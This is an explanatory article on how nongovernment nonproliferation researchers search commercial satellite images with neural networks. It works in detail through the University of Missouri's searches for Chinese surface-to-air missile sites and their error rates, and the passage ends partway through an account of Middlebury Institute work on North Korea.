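# How nonproliferation researchers outside government use deep learning on satellite images

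## Searching satellite images from outside government

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and to monitor existing arsenals and materials. Governments and international inspectors do most of this work, but a small field of open-source researchers outside government also studies missile bases, air-defense sites and nuclear plants. These researchers use only material that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy, and most belong to university groups, think tanks or nonprofits. Much of what they know about closed countries comes from commercial satellite images, and since about 2017 some have trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to help search those images.

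*Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, combines satellite images with budget documents, treaty disclosures and records requested under the US Freedom of Information Act. In 2010, Hans Kristensen of the Federation and a colleague, Robert Norris, used such documents to estimate the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads. Just before they published, the Obama administration declassified the actual number, 5,113, for the first time. Researchers can seldom check their estimates against official figures, which is the main reason their work is hard to judge.

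### Beside agencies and inspectors

Intelligence agencies have better satellites than outside researchers, as well as secret sources, but they have to protect both. In 2021 think tanks published pictures of Chinese missile silo fields, and US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, soon came close to confirming the finding. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in Good Authority at the time that the command had probably known about the silos long before. It may have kept quiet to hide its methods, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher line on China. Researchers outside government can decide when to publish. They can also include the image, so a skeptic can buy another picture of the same place and check.

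*Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, a 2019 article by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, separates monitoring, the gathering of relevant information, from verification, the judgment about whether a country has complied with an agreement. Cold War treaties protected each side's own satellites and sensors under the name "national technical means". Open-source researchers now have a public counterpart to some of these tools and can do a good deal of monitoring. The article argues that verification remains a policy judgment that only the states in an agreement can make.

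The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear material. By its own figures, it has about 870 safeguards staff, including about 275 inspectors it regularly sends into the field. It has run its own satellite imagery unit since 2001, according to Pabian (2015), *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, and it buys many of the same images as the think tanks. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* says the agency uses them to test states' declarations and plan visits. When something looks wrong, the agency can raise it with the state. Open-source researchers have no declaration to compare with the images and no right to inspect the site.

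The IAEA loses that advantage when it loses access. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and outsiders now depend on external methods such as satellite images to learn about its weapons program, as Georgia Tech notes. The IAEA's analysts now study North Korean sites from above, as open-source researchers do.

Researchers outside government tend to be short of money and training. Sharp images can cost more than an individual researcher can afford, and Korda, who works at the Federation, writes that most people in the field, Korda included, taught themselves. Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that also analyzes such images, adds that some analysts face smaller consequences than others for publishing something false.

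### What the satellites show

Analysts measure an image's sharpness by the width of ground that one pixel covers. A truck 12 m long spans 48 pixels in a 25 cm image, four in a 3 m image and about one in a 10 m image. Several companies now sell images at around 25 to 30 cm. *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a survey by IAEA specialists, gives half a meter as the useful threshold. In sharper images, an analyst can measure the height of a building and tell cars, shipping containers and nuclear fuel casks apart.

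The company Planet uses hundreds of small satellites to photograph Earth's whole land surface every day at 3 m resolution, clouds permitting. A researcher can watch a forest clearing turn into a road and then a row of buildings, and date each step to within days, but needs sharper images to identify a truck on the road.

The free images are coarser. The US Landsat satellites provide most of their color bands at 30 m resolution, which is enough to see large industrial areas, roads and railways. Europe's Sentinel-2 reaches 10 m in its sharpest bands, according to ESA's *Sentinel 2 Data Products and Access*, and its two satellites return to the same spot every five days. Lafitte and colleagues write that an analyst can detect a mine or the construction of a large nuclear complex at 10 m.

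Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses. It combines the echoes it collects along its path into one picture. In change detection, software compares two radar images taken from almost the same position on different dates and marks where the ground has changed. In an example from Korda, an ordinary photograph shows only a road, but the radar comparison shows that something disturbed its surface between the two dates, possibly heavy vehicles or construction. Radar often doesn't show what caused a change, and analysts then need an ordinary image to identify it.

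Thermal images record heat, which Lafitte and colleagues call the most relevant sign that an industrial site is running. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 m wide, so for years the method suited only big plants. The British company SatVu now advertises a resolution of 3.5 m in *High fidelity thermal intelligence from space*. Its second satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced that the refinery had made its first products from domestic crude, according to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026).

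No satellite can capture its finest detail and its widest area in the same image. *Imaging Modes*, by the radar company ICEYE, lists resolutions of 0.25 m over 5 by 5 km, 3 m over 30 by 50 km, and 27 m over 200 by 300 km. North Korea covers roughly 120,000 square kilometers, equal in area to two scenes in the widest mode or 4,800 in the sharpest. In the widest mode, a missile truck fills less than half a pixel.

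Optical satellites face the same bargain. Korda writes that some fleets now image the entire globe every day at 50 cm, but the published figures of Planet, which fits the description best, do not bear this out. In 2025 Planet gave the daily capacity of its 3 m satellites as more than 350 million square kilometers and that of its half-meter satellites as 400,000. At the second rate, one pass over the world's land would take about a year. The sharp satellites go where a customer points them, and a customer can only point at a place already under suspicion. (Ready-made mosaics at about a meter do cover most land, but they combine pictures of different ages, and a site newer than its picture is simply not there.)

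Watching a known site has become fairly easy, but finding an unknown one, which analysts call broad area search, remains hard. A good clue can narrow the search, as when a Chinese state television clip led Kristensen to a missile training ground. Without a clue, a person or a computer has to examine the whole area.

### How a network learns to search

The IAEA has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its analysts used to inspect every image they received, including the land around the target, and sometimes found things there that nobody had asked about. Lafitte and colleagues expected that analysts would have to stop doing this as the amount of data grew, and wanted software to suggest which images a person should examine. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) report in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that by 2024 the agency was using machine learning on large collections of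 data that included satellite images.

The usual software for finding objects is a convolutional neural network, a model that learns from labeled examples to recognize patterns in images. It takes in an image chip, a small square cut from a satellite image, as a grid of brightness values. The network slides many small filters over this grid. Each filter is a table of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, so the sum is high where the pixels match the filter's pattern. These sums form new grids, and another layer of filters slides over those. Early layers tend to respond to edges, and later ones to larger arrangements, such as a loop of road with pads along it. The last layer combines the results into a score between 0 and 1 for "this chip contains a site".

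Nobody writes the weights by hand. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, give an unusually full recipe for setting them, from the University of Missouri's search for air-defense sites:

1. People collect the coordinates of known sites, look at each in a sharp image, correct the position and throw out the doubtful ones. A more experienced analyst reviews the result.
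2. For every site they add four chips of ground without one, taken 5 km to the north, south, east and west. The landscape is therefore similar, and the network cannot succeed merely by telling farmland from desert.
3. A program multiplies the examples by mirroring every chip and turning it in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 144 versions of each. It also shifts the chips sideways, since a real search will rarely catch a site in the exact center.
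4. Training starts from a network that has already learned from 1.2 million ordinary photographs. Its filters need adjusting for the new task, but they do not start from nothing.
5. The training program feeds in a chip, compares the score with the label and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this for the whole collection, many times over.
6. The researchers test the network on chips they kept out of training. The Missouri team split its examples into five parts and let each part serve once as the test.

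The program then divides the territory into overlapping windows, in this case 256 m wide and spaced 64 m apart, so that a site lying across the edge of one window falls near the middle of another. It scores each window, discards those below a confidence threshold, and groups neighboring hits into candidate locations for a person to look at.

The threshold determines how much work that person gets. Marcum and colleagues set theirs at 99% because they judged that 50% would produce far too many false alarms to be practical. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but also any real sites that score below it. It doesn't improve the network, which still ranks the chips in the same order. A score of 0.99 also doesn't mean a 99% chance of a real site, because the network was trained on a collection in which one chip in five held a site, and in open country the share is more like one in many thousands.

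### Why rare objects cause so many false alarms

Three measures describe how well a search went. They are calculated from three counts: real sites reported (true positives, TP), reported locations that are not sites (false positives, FP) and real sites missed (false negatives, FN).

- Recall is the share of real sites that the search finds: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of reported sites that are real: TP / (TP + FP).
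- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A search with perfect recall and 1% precision has an F1 of about 2%, while the ordinary average of the two would be about 50%.

Suppose a territory covers a million chips, 20 of which contain one site each. The network has a recall of 95%, so it finds 19 of the 20 sites. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 999,980 empty chips. A person then looks at everything flagged, keeps all 19 sites and rejects 99.9% of the false alarms.

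| | Real sites | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 19 | about 10,000 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| After human review | 19 | about 10 | 95% | 66% | 78% |

The software alone classifies 99% of the chips correctly, but almost all the chips it flags are false alarms. It still cuts a million chips to about 10,000, which a reviewer can check in 28 hours at ten seconds each. Most of the precision in the final list comes from the reviewer, so the result depends heavily on how good that reviewer is. If the reviewer rejects 99% of the false alarms instead of 99.9%, about 100 remain and precision drops to 16%.

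An ordinary laboratory test would not reveal this problem. On a test set that is half sites and half empty ground, the same network's precision is 99%. Its error rate is unchanged, but the test set has fewer empty image chips that it could mistake for sites.

*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of this effect, from a network that detects a type of ocean wave in radar images and sends its detections to experts. Its precision was 0.794 on a test with equal numbers of wave and non-wave images, but 0.192 in operation, where about one image in twenty shows a wave. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.80 cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193 but lowered recall from 0.963 to 0.818, and more than half of the detections sent to experts were still false alarms.

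The team then built a better network and tested it on a held-out set with a realistic share of waves, where its precision was 0.927. On live data, precision fell to 0.794 and recall to 0.669, so even a careful test overestimated the network's performance. Missile sites are also rarer than the one-in-twenty rate for waves.

A project that uses deep learning to search satellite images can be judged by what it found, what it missed, and how the researchers checked the result before publishing it. Finds are easy to count, but counting misses requires ground truth, a list of the real sites to score the search against. For secret installations, that list usually comes from earlier searches of similar images, so a site that every search has overlooked isn't counted as a miss.

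Checking a finding against the same image may only repeat the original mistake. Pabian's examples of misidentified sites include a suspected uranium-enrichment plant in Syria that turned out to be a cotton mill, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that suggested a nuclear reactor but belonged to a hotel.

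## The University of Missouri's search for Chinese air-defense sites

In 2017 a team at the University of Missouri's Center for Geospatial Intelligence published the results of a search for surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites along the coast of southeastern China. Crews at a SAM site fire missiles at aircraft, usually from a ring of launch pads around a radar. SAM sites aren't nuclear installations, but governments often put air defenses next to whatever they most want to protect. An analyst who finds a new site may find something more important nearby, as Fox News' *Researchers using facial recognition tech to find Chinese missile sites* pointed out.

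The team mainly wanted to know how much a neural network helps a person search satellite images. Curt Davis, the center's director and a co-author of the paper, said that to his knowledge nobody had measured this before, according to *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China*, a beSpacific blog post that excerpts a WIRED report. He told Fox News that the method was still only a research tool but that the military could make good use of it. Marcum and colleagues give counts for almost every step, so readers can see where the search lost real sites.

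### A blogger's list of missile sites

The network's examples came from a list compiled by hand by Sean O'Connor, who wrote a blog about satellite images. In *Effective Searching in Google Earth* (2008), he explained the method. The viewer sets Google Earth to an altitude of 15,000 feet, works through each square of sharp imagery in six rows of about three and a half screens, and marks anything that looks out of place. The viewer identifies the marked objects afterward. If a reference book lists a launcher's rails as 30 feet long and the objects on the screen measure 20 feet, they belong to some other system.

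The list began with two rings of old Soviet sites around Moscow, which O'Connor located by laying a map from the CIA's public archive over the satellite picture. By January 2008 the list held more than 1,400 sites. Some came from other Google Earth users. One of them specialized in a single long-range Soviet system and found many of its sites in areas with blurry images, where O'Connor would not normally have spent time.

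A list made this way has systematic gaps, because O'Connor searched where Google had sharp images and skipped countries, such as Brazil, that the reference book listed as having no large SAM systems. The list also contained errors that O'Connor knew about. In *SAM Site Overview Improvements*, O'Connor (2012) planned to re-analyze the Chinese early-warning radars and move demolished sites into a historical section. Readers replied with more locations. One reported a new site south of Shanghai, and O'Connor judged from its six protective walls that it was for an older missile, the HQ-2, or was perhaps an old position being converted. Another reader assigned the site to a reserve regiment without giving a source.

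In the same exchange, O'Connor described spending about two hours searching images of the Syrian-Lebanese border for a mobile system that press reports had placed there, and finding nothing. Some of the images were more than two years old. The list is therefore much better on fixed positions than on truck-mounted missiles.

The list mixed active, inactive and abandoned sites with radars, barracks and test ranges, so the Missouri team had people look at each location in a sharp image and decide whether it was a SAM site. These reviewers didn't try to decide whether a site was in use, because an empty launch pad in one image is weak evidence that the site is inactive. Modern systems use mobile launchers, trucks that carry, raise and fire the missiles, and crews move these trucks between sites, take them on exercises or park them indoors. The reviewers accepted a location, occupied or not, if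 it had several launch areas and other features in a pattern they could confidently read as a SAM site.

After the second review, 2,570 locations remained. The team then removed another 361, or 14%, because their launch pads did not fit inside a square about 250 m wide. The networks could take in only 227 by 227 pixels, at one meter per pixel. Of the 2,209 sites left, 357 were in Egypt, 230 in Russia, 170 in Syria and 108 in China. The study therefore tested the search on compact, fixed sites of a kind that people could already recognize from above, and how well the search would find larger sites is unknown.

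### From 94 sites to 893,376 images

Marcum and colleagues first trained four network designs on the worldwide collection. The deepest, ResNet-101, has 100 layers of filters and was the most accurate, at about 96.5%. Accuracy here is the average of the share of sites recognized and the share of empty chips rejected. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point when it was tested on black-and-white images, so it seems to rely mostly on shape.

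The team did not use this network for the search because it had trained on the worldwide collection, which included the 14 known sites in the search area. That would have made those sites unfairly easy to find. SAM sites also vary a good deal between countries, and the team suspected that a network trained only on Chinese sites would do better in China.

Leaving out those 14 sites reduced the Chinese collection from 108 to 94. The team made 144 versions of each picture by mirroring and rotating it. It used each version in color and in black and white, and in 33 positions (the original and shifts of 10, 20, 30 or 40 m in each of eight directions). This produced 9,504 versions per site, or 893,376 images in all. The same steps turned the 376 chips of empty ground, four for each site, into about 3.6 million.

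The copies add no new sites to the network's training data, so if none of the 94 sites has its launch pads in a half circle, none of the 893,376 images shows that layout.

In the laboratory test, the Chinese version of ResNet-101 reached an accuracy of 98.2%, against 96.4% for the worldwide version. Marcum and colleagues call this strong evidence for training a separate network for each region. The evidence is weaker than that, because the worldwide version was tested on sites from all over the world and the Chinese version only on Chinese sites, which look more alike, so the Chinese test may have been easier. A fair comparison would score both networks on the same Chinese sites.

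Each fifth of the Chinese collection also held only about 19 sites, so missing one lowers recall for that fifth by about 5 percentage points. Average recall rose from 94.1% to 96.7%, a gain of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the 5-point standard deviation of the five results behind the second figure.

The team made a related mistake with the worldwide results. It treated differences of 0.1 percentage points as statistically significant because the training collection held 1.6 million images. But those images were altered copies of 11,045 originals, and the team tested only on originals. With 2,209 sites, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about two sites.

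Region-specific training may still be a good idea. Fewer than 100 real examples were enough to build a working search tool, and this result is more useful to open-source researchers because many of the things they look for number only in the dozens.

### From 19.7 million chips to 2,079 candidates

The team searched ten cells on the coast facing Taiwan, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Together, the cells contained about 94,000 square kilometers of land. The team deliberately included three cells with no known SAM site.

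The search excluded about 5,120 square kilometers, or 5.5% of the land, because the available images had a resolution of 2 m or worse. The program cut images of the rest into 19.7 million overlapping chips. The network gave 9,278 of them a score of at least 99%, the team's threshold.

Many of those chips showed the same place. With windows only 64 m apart, a real site ought to set off several neighboring chips. The next program made use of this:

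1. It gave each flagged chip extra weight for every other flagged chip within 150 m, with closer neighbors counting for more.
2. It moved each point toward the weighted center of the points around it and repeated this until the points had almost stopped moving. Points that ended up together formed a cluster.
3. It added up the weights in each cluster and ranked the clusters from highest to lowest.
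4. It discarded any flagged chip that had no flagged neighbor.

Human reviewers then had 2,079 candidate sites to examine. If each candidate covers the area of one image chip, the reviewers had to look at 136 square kilometers, or 0.15% of the land the network had processed. Fifteen of the candidates, about one in 139, were real SAM sites.

The false alarms were spread very unevenly. One cell had about 9 candidates per 1,000 square kilometers and another had 62. A cell with a single SAM site produced 494 candidates, nearly a quarter of the total.

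### People with and without the network

Three undergraduates searched the area by eye. They averaged about 700 hours of experience making maps from satellite images, and their supervisor rated them well above average, but none had looked for SAM sites before. They received an hour's briefing, about 15 printed examples from other parts of China and a page of advice. They worked through the area in mapping software, marked the sites they found and recorded their time.

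Six other people reviewed the network's candidates in a web browser. The page showed each candidate close up, beside a wider view of its surroundings. Reviewers pressed one key to accept a candidate, another to reject it and a third to go back and correct a mistake. Four of the six, three students and a recent graduate, had never analyzed satellite images. The other two, Davis and a student who had done such work in the military, each had at least 1,000 hours of experience. Davis had written the briefing given to the first group, and the other five reviewers got the same one.

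| Searcher | Method | Time | Sites found (of 16) | False reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | By eye | 76.8 hours | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Student 2 | By eye | 61.5 hours | 12 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Student 3 | By eye | 41.5 hours | 14 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Novice 1 | With network | 34.9 minutes | 15 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Novice 2 | With network | 49.5 minutes | 15 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Novice 3 | With network | 45.0 minutes | 11 | 1 | 78.6% |
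| Novice 4 | With network | 39.9 minutes | 14 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Davis | With network | 26.5 minutes | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Former military analyst | With network | 59.4 minutes | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |

The students searching by eye took an average of 59.9 hours and had an average F1 score of 90.0%. The novices took an average of 42.3 minutes and scored 89.9%, while the experienced reviewers took 43.0 minutes and scored 96.8%. The novices spent just over a second on each candidate.

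The averages of 90.0% and 89.9% are this close largely by luck. Finding 14 sites instead of 15, with no false reports, lowers a person's F1 score by 3.5 points, so a difference of 0.1 points is not meaningful in groups of three and four. Each group also had one person who did much worse than the rest. Without those two people, the averages would be 95.0% by eye and 93.6% with the network.

Nobody searched both by eye and with the network. The people who searched by eye had experience with images and the novices who used the network did not, so the groups differed in both method and experience. Marcum and colleagues consider it a very important finding that complete beginners matched people with hundreds of hours of practice. It would be important if beginners would have done worse without the network, which seems likely, but the team did not measure that. The report excerpted by beSpacific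 says the software matched "expert human imagery analysts", but those analysts were the three undergraduates who searched by eye, and the team did not test any experienced analysts that way.

Davis is also an awkward test subject because he had studied O'Connor's list, which contained 14 of the 16 sites, to write the briefing. This probably made little difference, since the former military analyst had not studied the list and got the same result. The best of the students searching by eye also scored 96.8%. That was the highest score anyone could have reached with the network, because one site was missing from the list of candidates.

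### What "81 times faster" leaves out

The paper's best-known claim is that the network made the search 81 times faster. The team started with the average time for a search by eye and subtracted 2.7 hours for the coarse images that the network had skipped. It then divided the remaining 57.2 hours by the 42.3 minutes that the novices took with the network's help. The comparison covers only the time people spent looking at images.

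The human review took 42 minutes, but SpaceNews reported that the computer had searched the whole area in under an hour. The computer actually needed about 13 hours to score the chips on four graphics processors, after a preparation step that took up to 8 hours per cell. Preparing the training images and training the network had already taken about 23 hours of computer time. Training, scoring and review together took about 37 hours, so in elapsed time the method was about one and a half times as fast as a student. If the computer prepared the ten cells one after another, that step made the method slower than a student.

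The figure also excludes the work of making the labels. Checking 94 Chinese sites in sharp images takes perhaps a day, but O'Connor and other volunteers had already spent years finding them. A team looking for something that nobody has cataloged would first have to find examples itself.

How much this matters depends on how often the network gets used. A single search of 94,000 square kilometers is manageable by eye, as the three students showed. China as a whole is more than 100 times larger than the area the network processed. At the students' pace, one person would need more than 6,000 hours to search it, or about three years of full-time work. At the novices' pace, reviewing the candidates would take about 76 hours. Nobody would have to train the network again, and the computer can work through the night. (The estimate assumes that the rest of the country produces false alarms at the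 same average rate, and the ten cells suggest that the rate could be very different elsewhere.)

### New sites and missed sites

All three students who searched by eye found two SAM sites missing from O'Connor's list. One was in a cell where the list had none. The other had its launch pads in a half circle, unlike any of the more than 100 Chinese sites in the collection, and it faced east toward Taiwan. Marcum and colleagues conclude that this second site very likely holds a long-range system to defend the airspace over the Taiwan Strait.

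The network also flagged both of these sites. Five of the six reviewers accepted both, and the sixth, a novice, missed the half circle. The network did not discover any site in this study that people had not already found, since the students had finished their search before its results came in. But it had not trained on either of the two sites, and one had an unfamiliar layout, so it could recognize sites somewhat different from its training examples.

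The computer-assisted search missed a site in the north of the search area, although the network recognized it in one chip with a score of 99.999%. None of the neighboring chips reached 99%, so the clustering program treated the detection as a stray point and removed it before any of the six reviewers could assess it. All three students searching by eye found the site.

The team noticed the loss because the site was on O'Connor's list. In a region without such a list, nobody would have known to look for it. The case is also a reason to be cautious about very high scores, since moving the window by 64 m brought this one below the threshold. One remedy would be to show reviewers any isolated chip with an extremely high score. The paper mentions that the clustering settings could be changed, but the team did not try this. The paper also doesn't give the number of isolated chips, which would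 be needed to estimate the extra work.

Skipping the coarse images did no harm in this case, because none of the 16 sites was on the land they covered. Again, the team could tell only because it already knew where the sites were. Most of the skipped land was rural and thinly populated, and a government that wanted to build something unnoticed might well choose such a place.

The total of 16 sites is partly a product of the search, because it combines the 14 on O'Connor's list with two that the students added. Marcum and colleagues say they are extremely confident in the total because several people searched the area in two different ways and nobody found a seventeenth site. But the reviewers could see only what the network had flagged, the network was trained on O'Connor's list, and everyone worked from Davis's briefing. All nine people could have missed a site that looked different from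 those on the list and in the briefing.

### Why the test predicted too many false alarms

In the laboratory test, according to the paper, the network had a false-alarm rate of 1.6% at the 99% threshold. At that rate, the real search of 19.7 million chips would have produced about 315,000 false alarms. The network flagged only 9,278 chips, including real sites, so its false-alarm rate in the search was less than 0.05%, which is less than a thirtieth of the rate in the test.

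Part of the gap may come from how the team counted. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 0.3% at a threshold of 50%, and raising the threshold can't create false alarms. So the 1.6% may include empty chips that the network rejected with less than 99% confidence.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would mean about 59,000 false alarms, more than six times the real number. The test had only 376 chips of empty ground, too few to give a better estimate, so 0.3% corresponds to about one mistake. By the usual statistical methods, one mistake in 376 is compatible with a true rate between 0.007% and 1.5%, or about 1,300 to 290,000 false alarms in this search.

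A larger test of the same kind could still have given the wrong false-alarm rate, because all the empty chips came from land 5 km from a known SAM site. A search covers all the land, including large areas where nothing resembles a ring of launch pads. The sevenfold difference between cells shows how strongly the rate depends on the landscape.

The real search was easier for the Missouri network than the test, whereas the ocean-wave network studied by Pinelo and colleagues did worse on live data. A team can find out whether a real search will be easier or harder than the test by running its network on a sample of the territory it plans to search and counting the detections.

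Recall also rose, from 94.5% in the test at the 99% threshold to 100% in the search, where the network flagged all 16 sites in at least one chip. The clustering program then discarded one of them. The moving window gave the network several chances to detect each site, instead of the single chance it had in the test.

Even so, SAM sites are so rare that more than 99% of the candidates were wrong, despite a false-alarm rate below 0.05%.

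### Looking for the parts of a site

Three years later the Missouri group tried to reduce the number of false candidates. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) used the same area and the same 16 sites. They reasoned that a SAM site consists of recognizable parts. A quarry or a traffic circle may look like a ring of launch pads from a distance, but it has no launchers.

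The new search had four steps:

1. A newer network looked for whole sites, and an improved clustering program grouped the results. This produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites.
2. Separate networks looked for launch pads, missiles, mobile launchers and groups of launchers.
3. For each candidate, a program summarized what these networks had detected within 150 m of its center, for example the number of launch-pad detections or the highest score for a launcher.
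4. Another program combined these numbers and decided whether to keep the candidate.

The team tried several programs for the last step. The simplest kept a candidate if any one type of part passed its threshold. Another was a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. A third combined five if-then rules, written by experts, with weights learned from data.

The table shows what the software delivered before anyone reviewed it.

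| Software | Sites found (of 16) | False candidates | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 15 | 2,064 | 94% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 network, whole sites only | 16 | 338 | 100% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| With launch pads only | 13 | 9 | 81% | 59% | 68% |
| With all parts, best F1 | 15 | 11 | 94% | 58% | 71% |
| With all parts, no site lost | 16 | 39 | 100% | 29% | 45% |

Without the parts, the newer network and clustering removed more than four fifths of the false candidates and recovered the site that had disappeared in 2017. Adding the parts reduced the total number of false candidates and missed sites from 338 to 12, or by 96%, but lost one real site. The best version that kept all 16 sites reduced these errors by 88%.

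Reducing the number of candidates saves little time in a search of this size, since the 2017 reviewers needed only 42 minutes. It would matter more for a country the size of China, where, by the same rough scaling as before, the 2017 method would produce about 225,000 candidates and the version that kept every site about 6,000. Reviewers could then spend a minute on each candidate instead of a second.

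These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat. Cannaday and colleagues tested more than 200 combinations of parts, summaries and programs, and the published tables list those that scored highest on these 16 sites. With so many combinations and so few sites, some will do well by chance, and several of the leading versions differ by only one or two sites and a few false candidates. The team could identify the version that lost no site only because they knew where all the sites were, and in a new region nobody would know which version to choose. A test on a second search area, with settings fixed in advance, would show how much of the improvement remains.

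The follow-up is more informative about small objects. Using launch pads alone, with a simple threshold, gave an F1 score of 68%. Adding missiles and launchers raised it to 71%, with two more sites found and two more false candidates. Launch pads are large and fixed, but launchers and missiles are small and often away, so an analyst can infer very little from their absence.

Detecting launchers was more useful for deciding which candidates to review first. The team ranked all the candidates and calculated the average position of the 16 real sites. A perfect ranking would give 8.5. The average was 139.9 using the 2017 network's scores and 62.8 using the 2020 network's. Adding launcher detections lowered it to about 28, a bigger improvement than any other single part gave. Using all the parts, weighted by expert judgment, lowered it to 15.9, so a reviewer starting at the top of the list would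 find most of the real sites early.

One experiment suggests that a detector for small objects may respond partly to their surroundings. Cannaday and colleagues retrained some of the networks with additional counterexamples to make them ignore the launch pad and respond only to the object on it. The launcher detector ranked the sites almost as well as before, but the missile detector became much worse. The average rank of the real sites slipped from about 44 to 79, which was worse than the whole-site network had done alone. The team suggests that the extra counterexamples made the task ambiguous for the networks. It also seems likely that the original missile detector had been getting much of its information from the pad. Relying on the pad does no harm in a search for SAM sites, but such a detector could fail on a missile parked in a field.

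Launchers away from any prepared site are even harder to find. Davis told SpaceNews in 2017 that a computer could find most of North Korea's fixed missile sites, but that tracking its mobile launchers took human skill because they can stay hidden in caves and come out only to fire.

A later doctoral thesis from the university, *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects*, uses the method of combining parts to find construction sites and reports that it improves detection there too. It also describes ways to find engineering vehicles, such as combining the outputs of several networks and using images with eight color bands instead of the usual three. Construction sites and their machines particularly interest open-source researchers, who would like to notice a secret facility before it is finished. Another chapter combines several detectors to locate individual SAM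 launchers more precisely.

### How the team checked and published its findings

In the 2017 study, the team tested the network on chips kept out of training, compared the results with O'Connor's list, and had several people search independently. The independent searches are the main support for the two new sites. All three students marked both, and the team agreed after examining the images. Marcum and colleagues report no confirmation from later images, radar or an outside specialist. The identification is probably correct, since few other structures look like a SAM site, but the only evidence for the half-circle site's presumed purpose is its shape and the direction it faces.

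The 2020 study measured its results against the same 16 sites, so any mistake in that list would affect those results too. Both papers appeared in remote sensing journals. The 2017 team also put a demonstration online, where visitors could look for Chinese SAM sites with the same images and algorithms, according to SpaceNews.

Readers can check the 2017 findings because the paper prints the coordinates of all 16 sites. The coordinates of the 14 known sites have four decimal places, enough to place a point within about ten meters. These 14 sites were already public on O'Connor's blog. The paper also shows a picture of each of the two new sites, which the blog had not listed, alongside its location, but doesn't discuss whether to publish them.

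## The Middlebury Institute's searches for missile sites in North Korea and Saudi Arabia

Unlike the Missouri researchers, who specialized in image processing, the researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, were weapons specialists who took up image processing. The center dates from 1989 and belongs to Middlebury College in Vermont, which also runs a graduate school in Monterey, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. According to the center's own announcement, *CNS Expands with New Vermont Office* (2025), it is the largest nongovernmental organization in the United States that works only on nonproliferation research and training.

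The center's best-known finds include a missile factory in Saudi Arabia and a probable uranium-enrichment plant in North Korea. People found both mostly by looking at pictures. The center also ran one search that relied heavily on machine learning, but as far as the public record shows, it has not led to a confirmed site.

### How the center's analysts work

Jeffrey Lewis, who led the center's East Asia program, told Photonics Focus in *Satellite warriors* that analysts never see a nuclear weapon and are lucky to see a vehicle carrying one. They study buildings and roads instead. If a factory grows, it may be increasing production, and if an army rebuilds a missile base, a new missile may be on its way.

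The center's relationship with Planet has given it unusually good access to images. According to Middlebury, its analysts used satellite images to find exactly where North Korea had carried out its two most recent missile tests, and studied the burn marks on the ground for clues to the type of missile.

In 2018 Lewis and two colleagues, Grace Liu and Dave Schmerler, searched for a secret enrichment plant in North Korea that the writer Ankit Panda had information about. They went through every video they could find of two facilities, worked out where each scene had been filmed, and crossed buildings off a list. Lewis called this exhausting in a podcast episode, *North Korea’s New Old Enrichment Site* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2018). The team identified Kangson as the plant's probable location. The same year, Lewis and Schmerler studied a long-known missile base at Yeongjeo-dong and identified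 a second site seven miles away. No one seems to have reported that site in open sources before, according to NK News' *What to make of ongoing activity at North Korea’s Yeongjeo-dong missile base*.

The analysts also check what they see in images against other kinds of evidence. In February 2022, they saw in radar images that Russian armored vehicles near Belgorod had left their parking rows and lined up on a road. They told reporters that an invasion of Ukraine was one or two days away, but the reporters thought the image looked blurry and could not use it. The analysts then opened the traffic layer of Google Maps and, at about 3:30 in the morning, saw a traffic jam at the same spot. The jam, which was caused by roadblocks, was an independent check because a mistake in reading the radar image could not have produced it.

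None of these accounts describes the center using a neural network. In a flyer, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) listed a crowdsourcing site for satellite images called Geo4Nonpro, a database of North Korean missile tests, and research on uranium mining, none of which involved machine learning. The center doesn't appear to have published any search for missile bases or air-defense sites that used a network it trained itself. Marcum and colleagues, who searched for Chinese air-defense sites, all worked at the University of Missouri, so that search was not a joint project with the center.

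### Hundreds of candidates in North Korea

The center came closest to an automated search in a project with Planet and OmniSci, a company whose database software ran on graphics processors and let analysts filter very large maps interactively. The idea came from the analysts' experience. OmniSci explained that North Korea often hides the sites they look for at the ends of new mountain roads, so a map of new roads might lead them to new sites.

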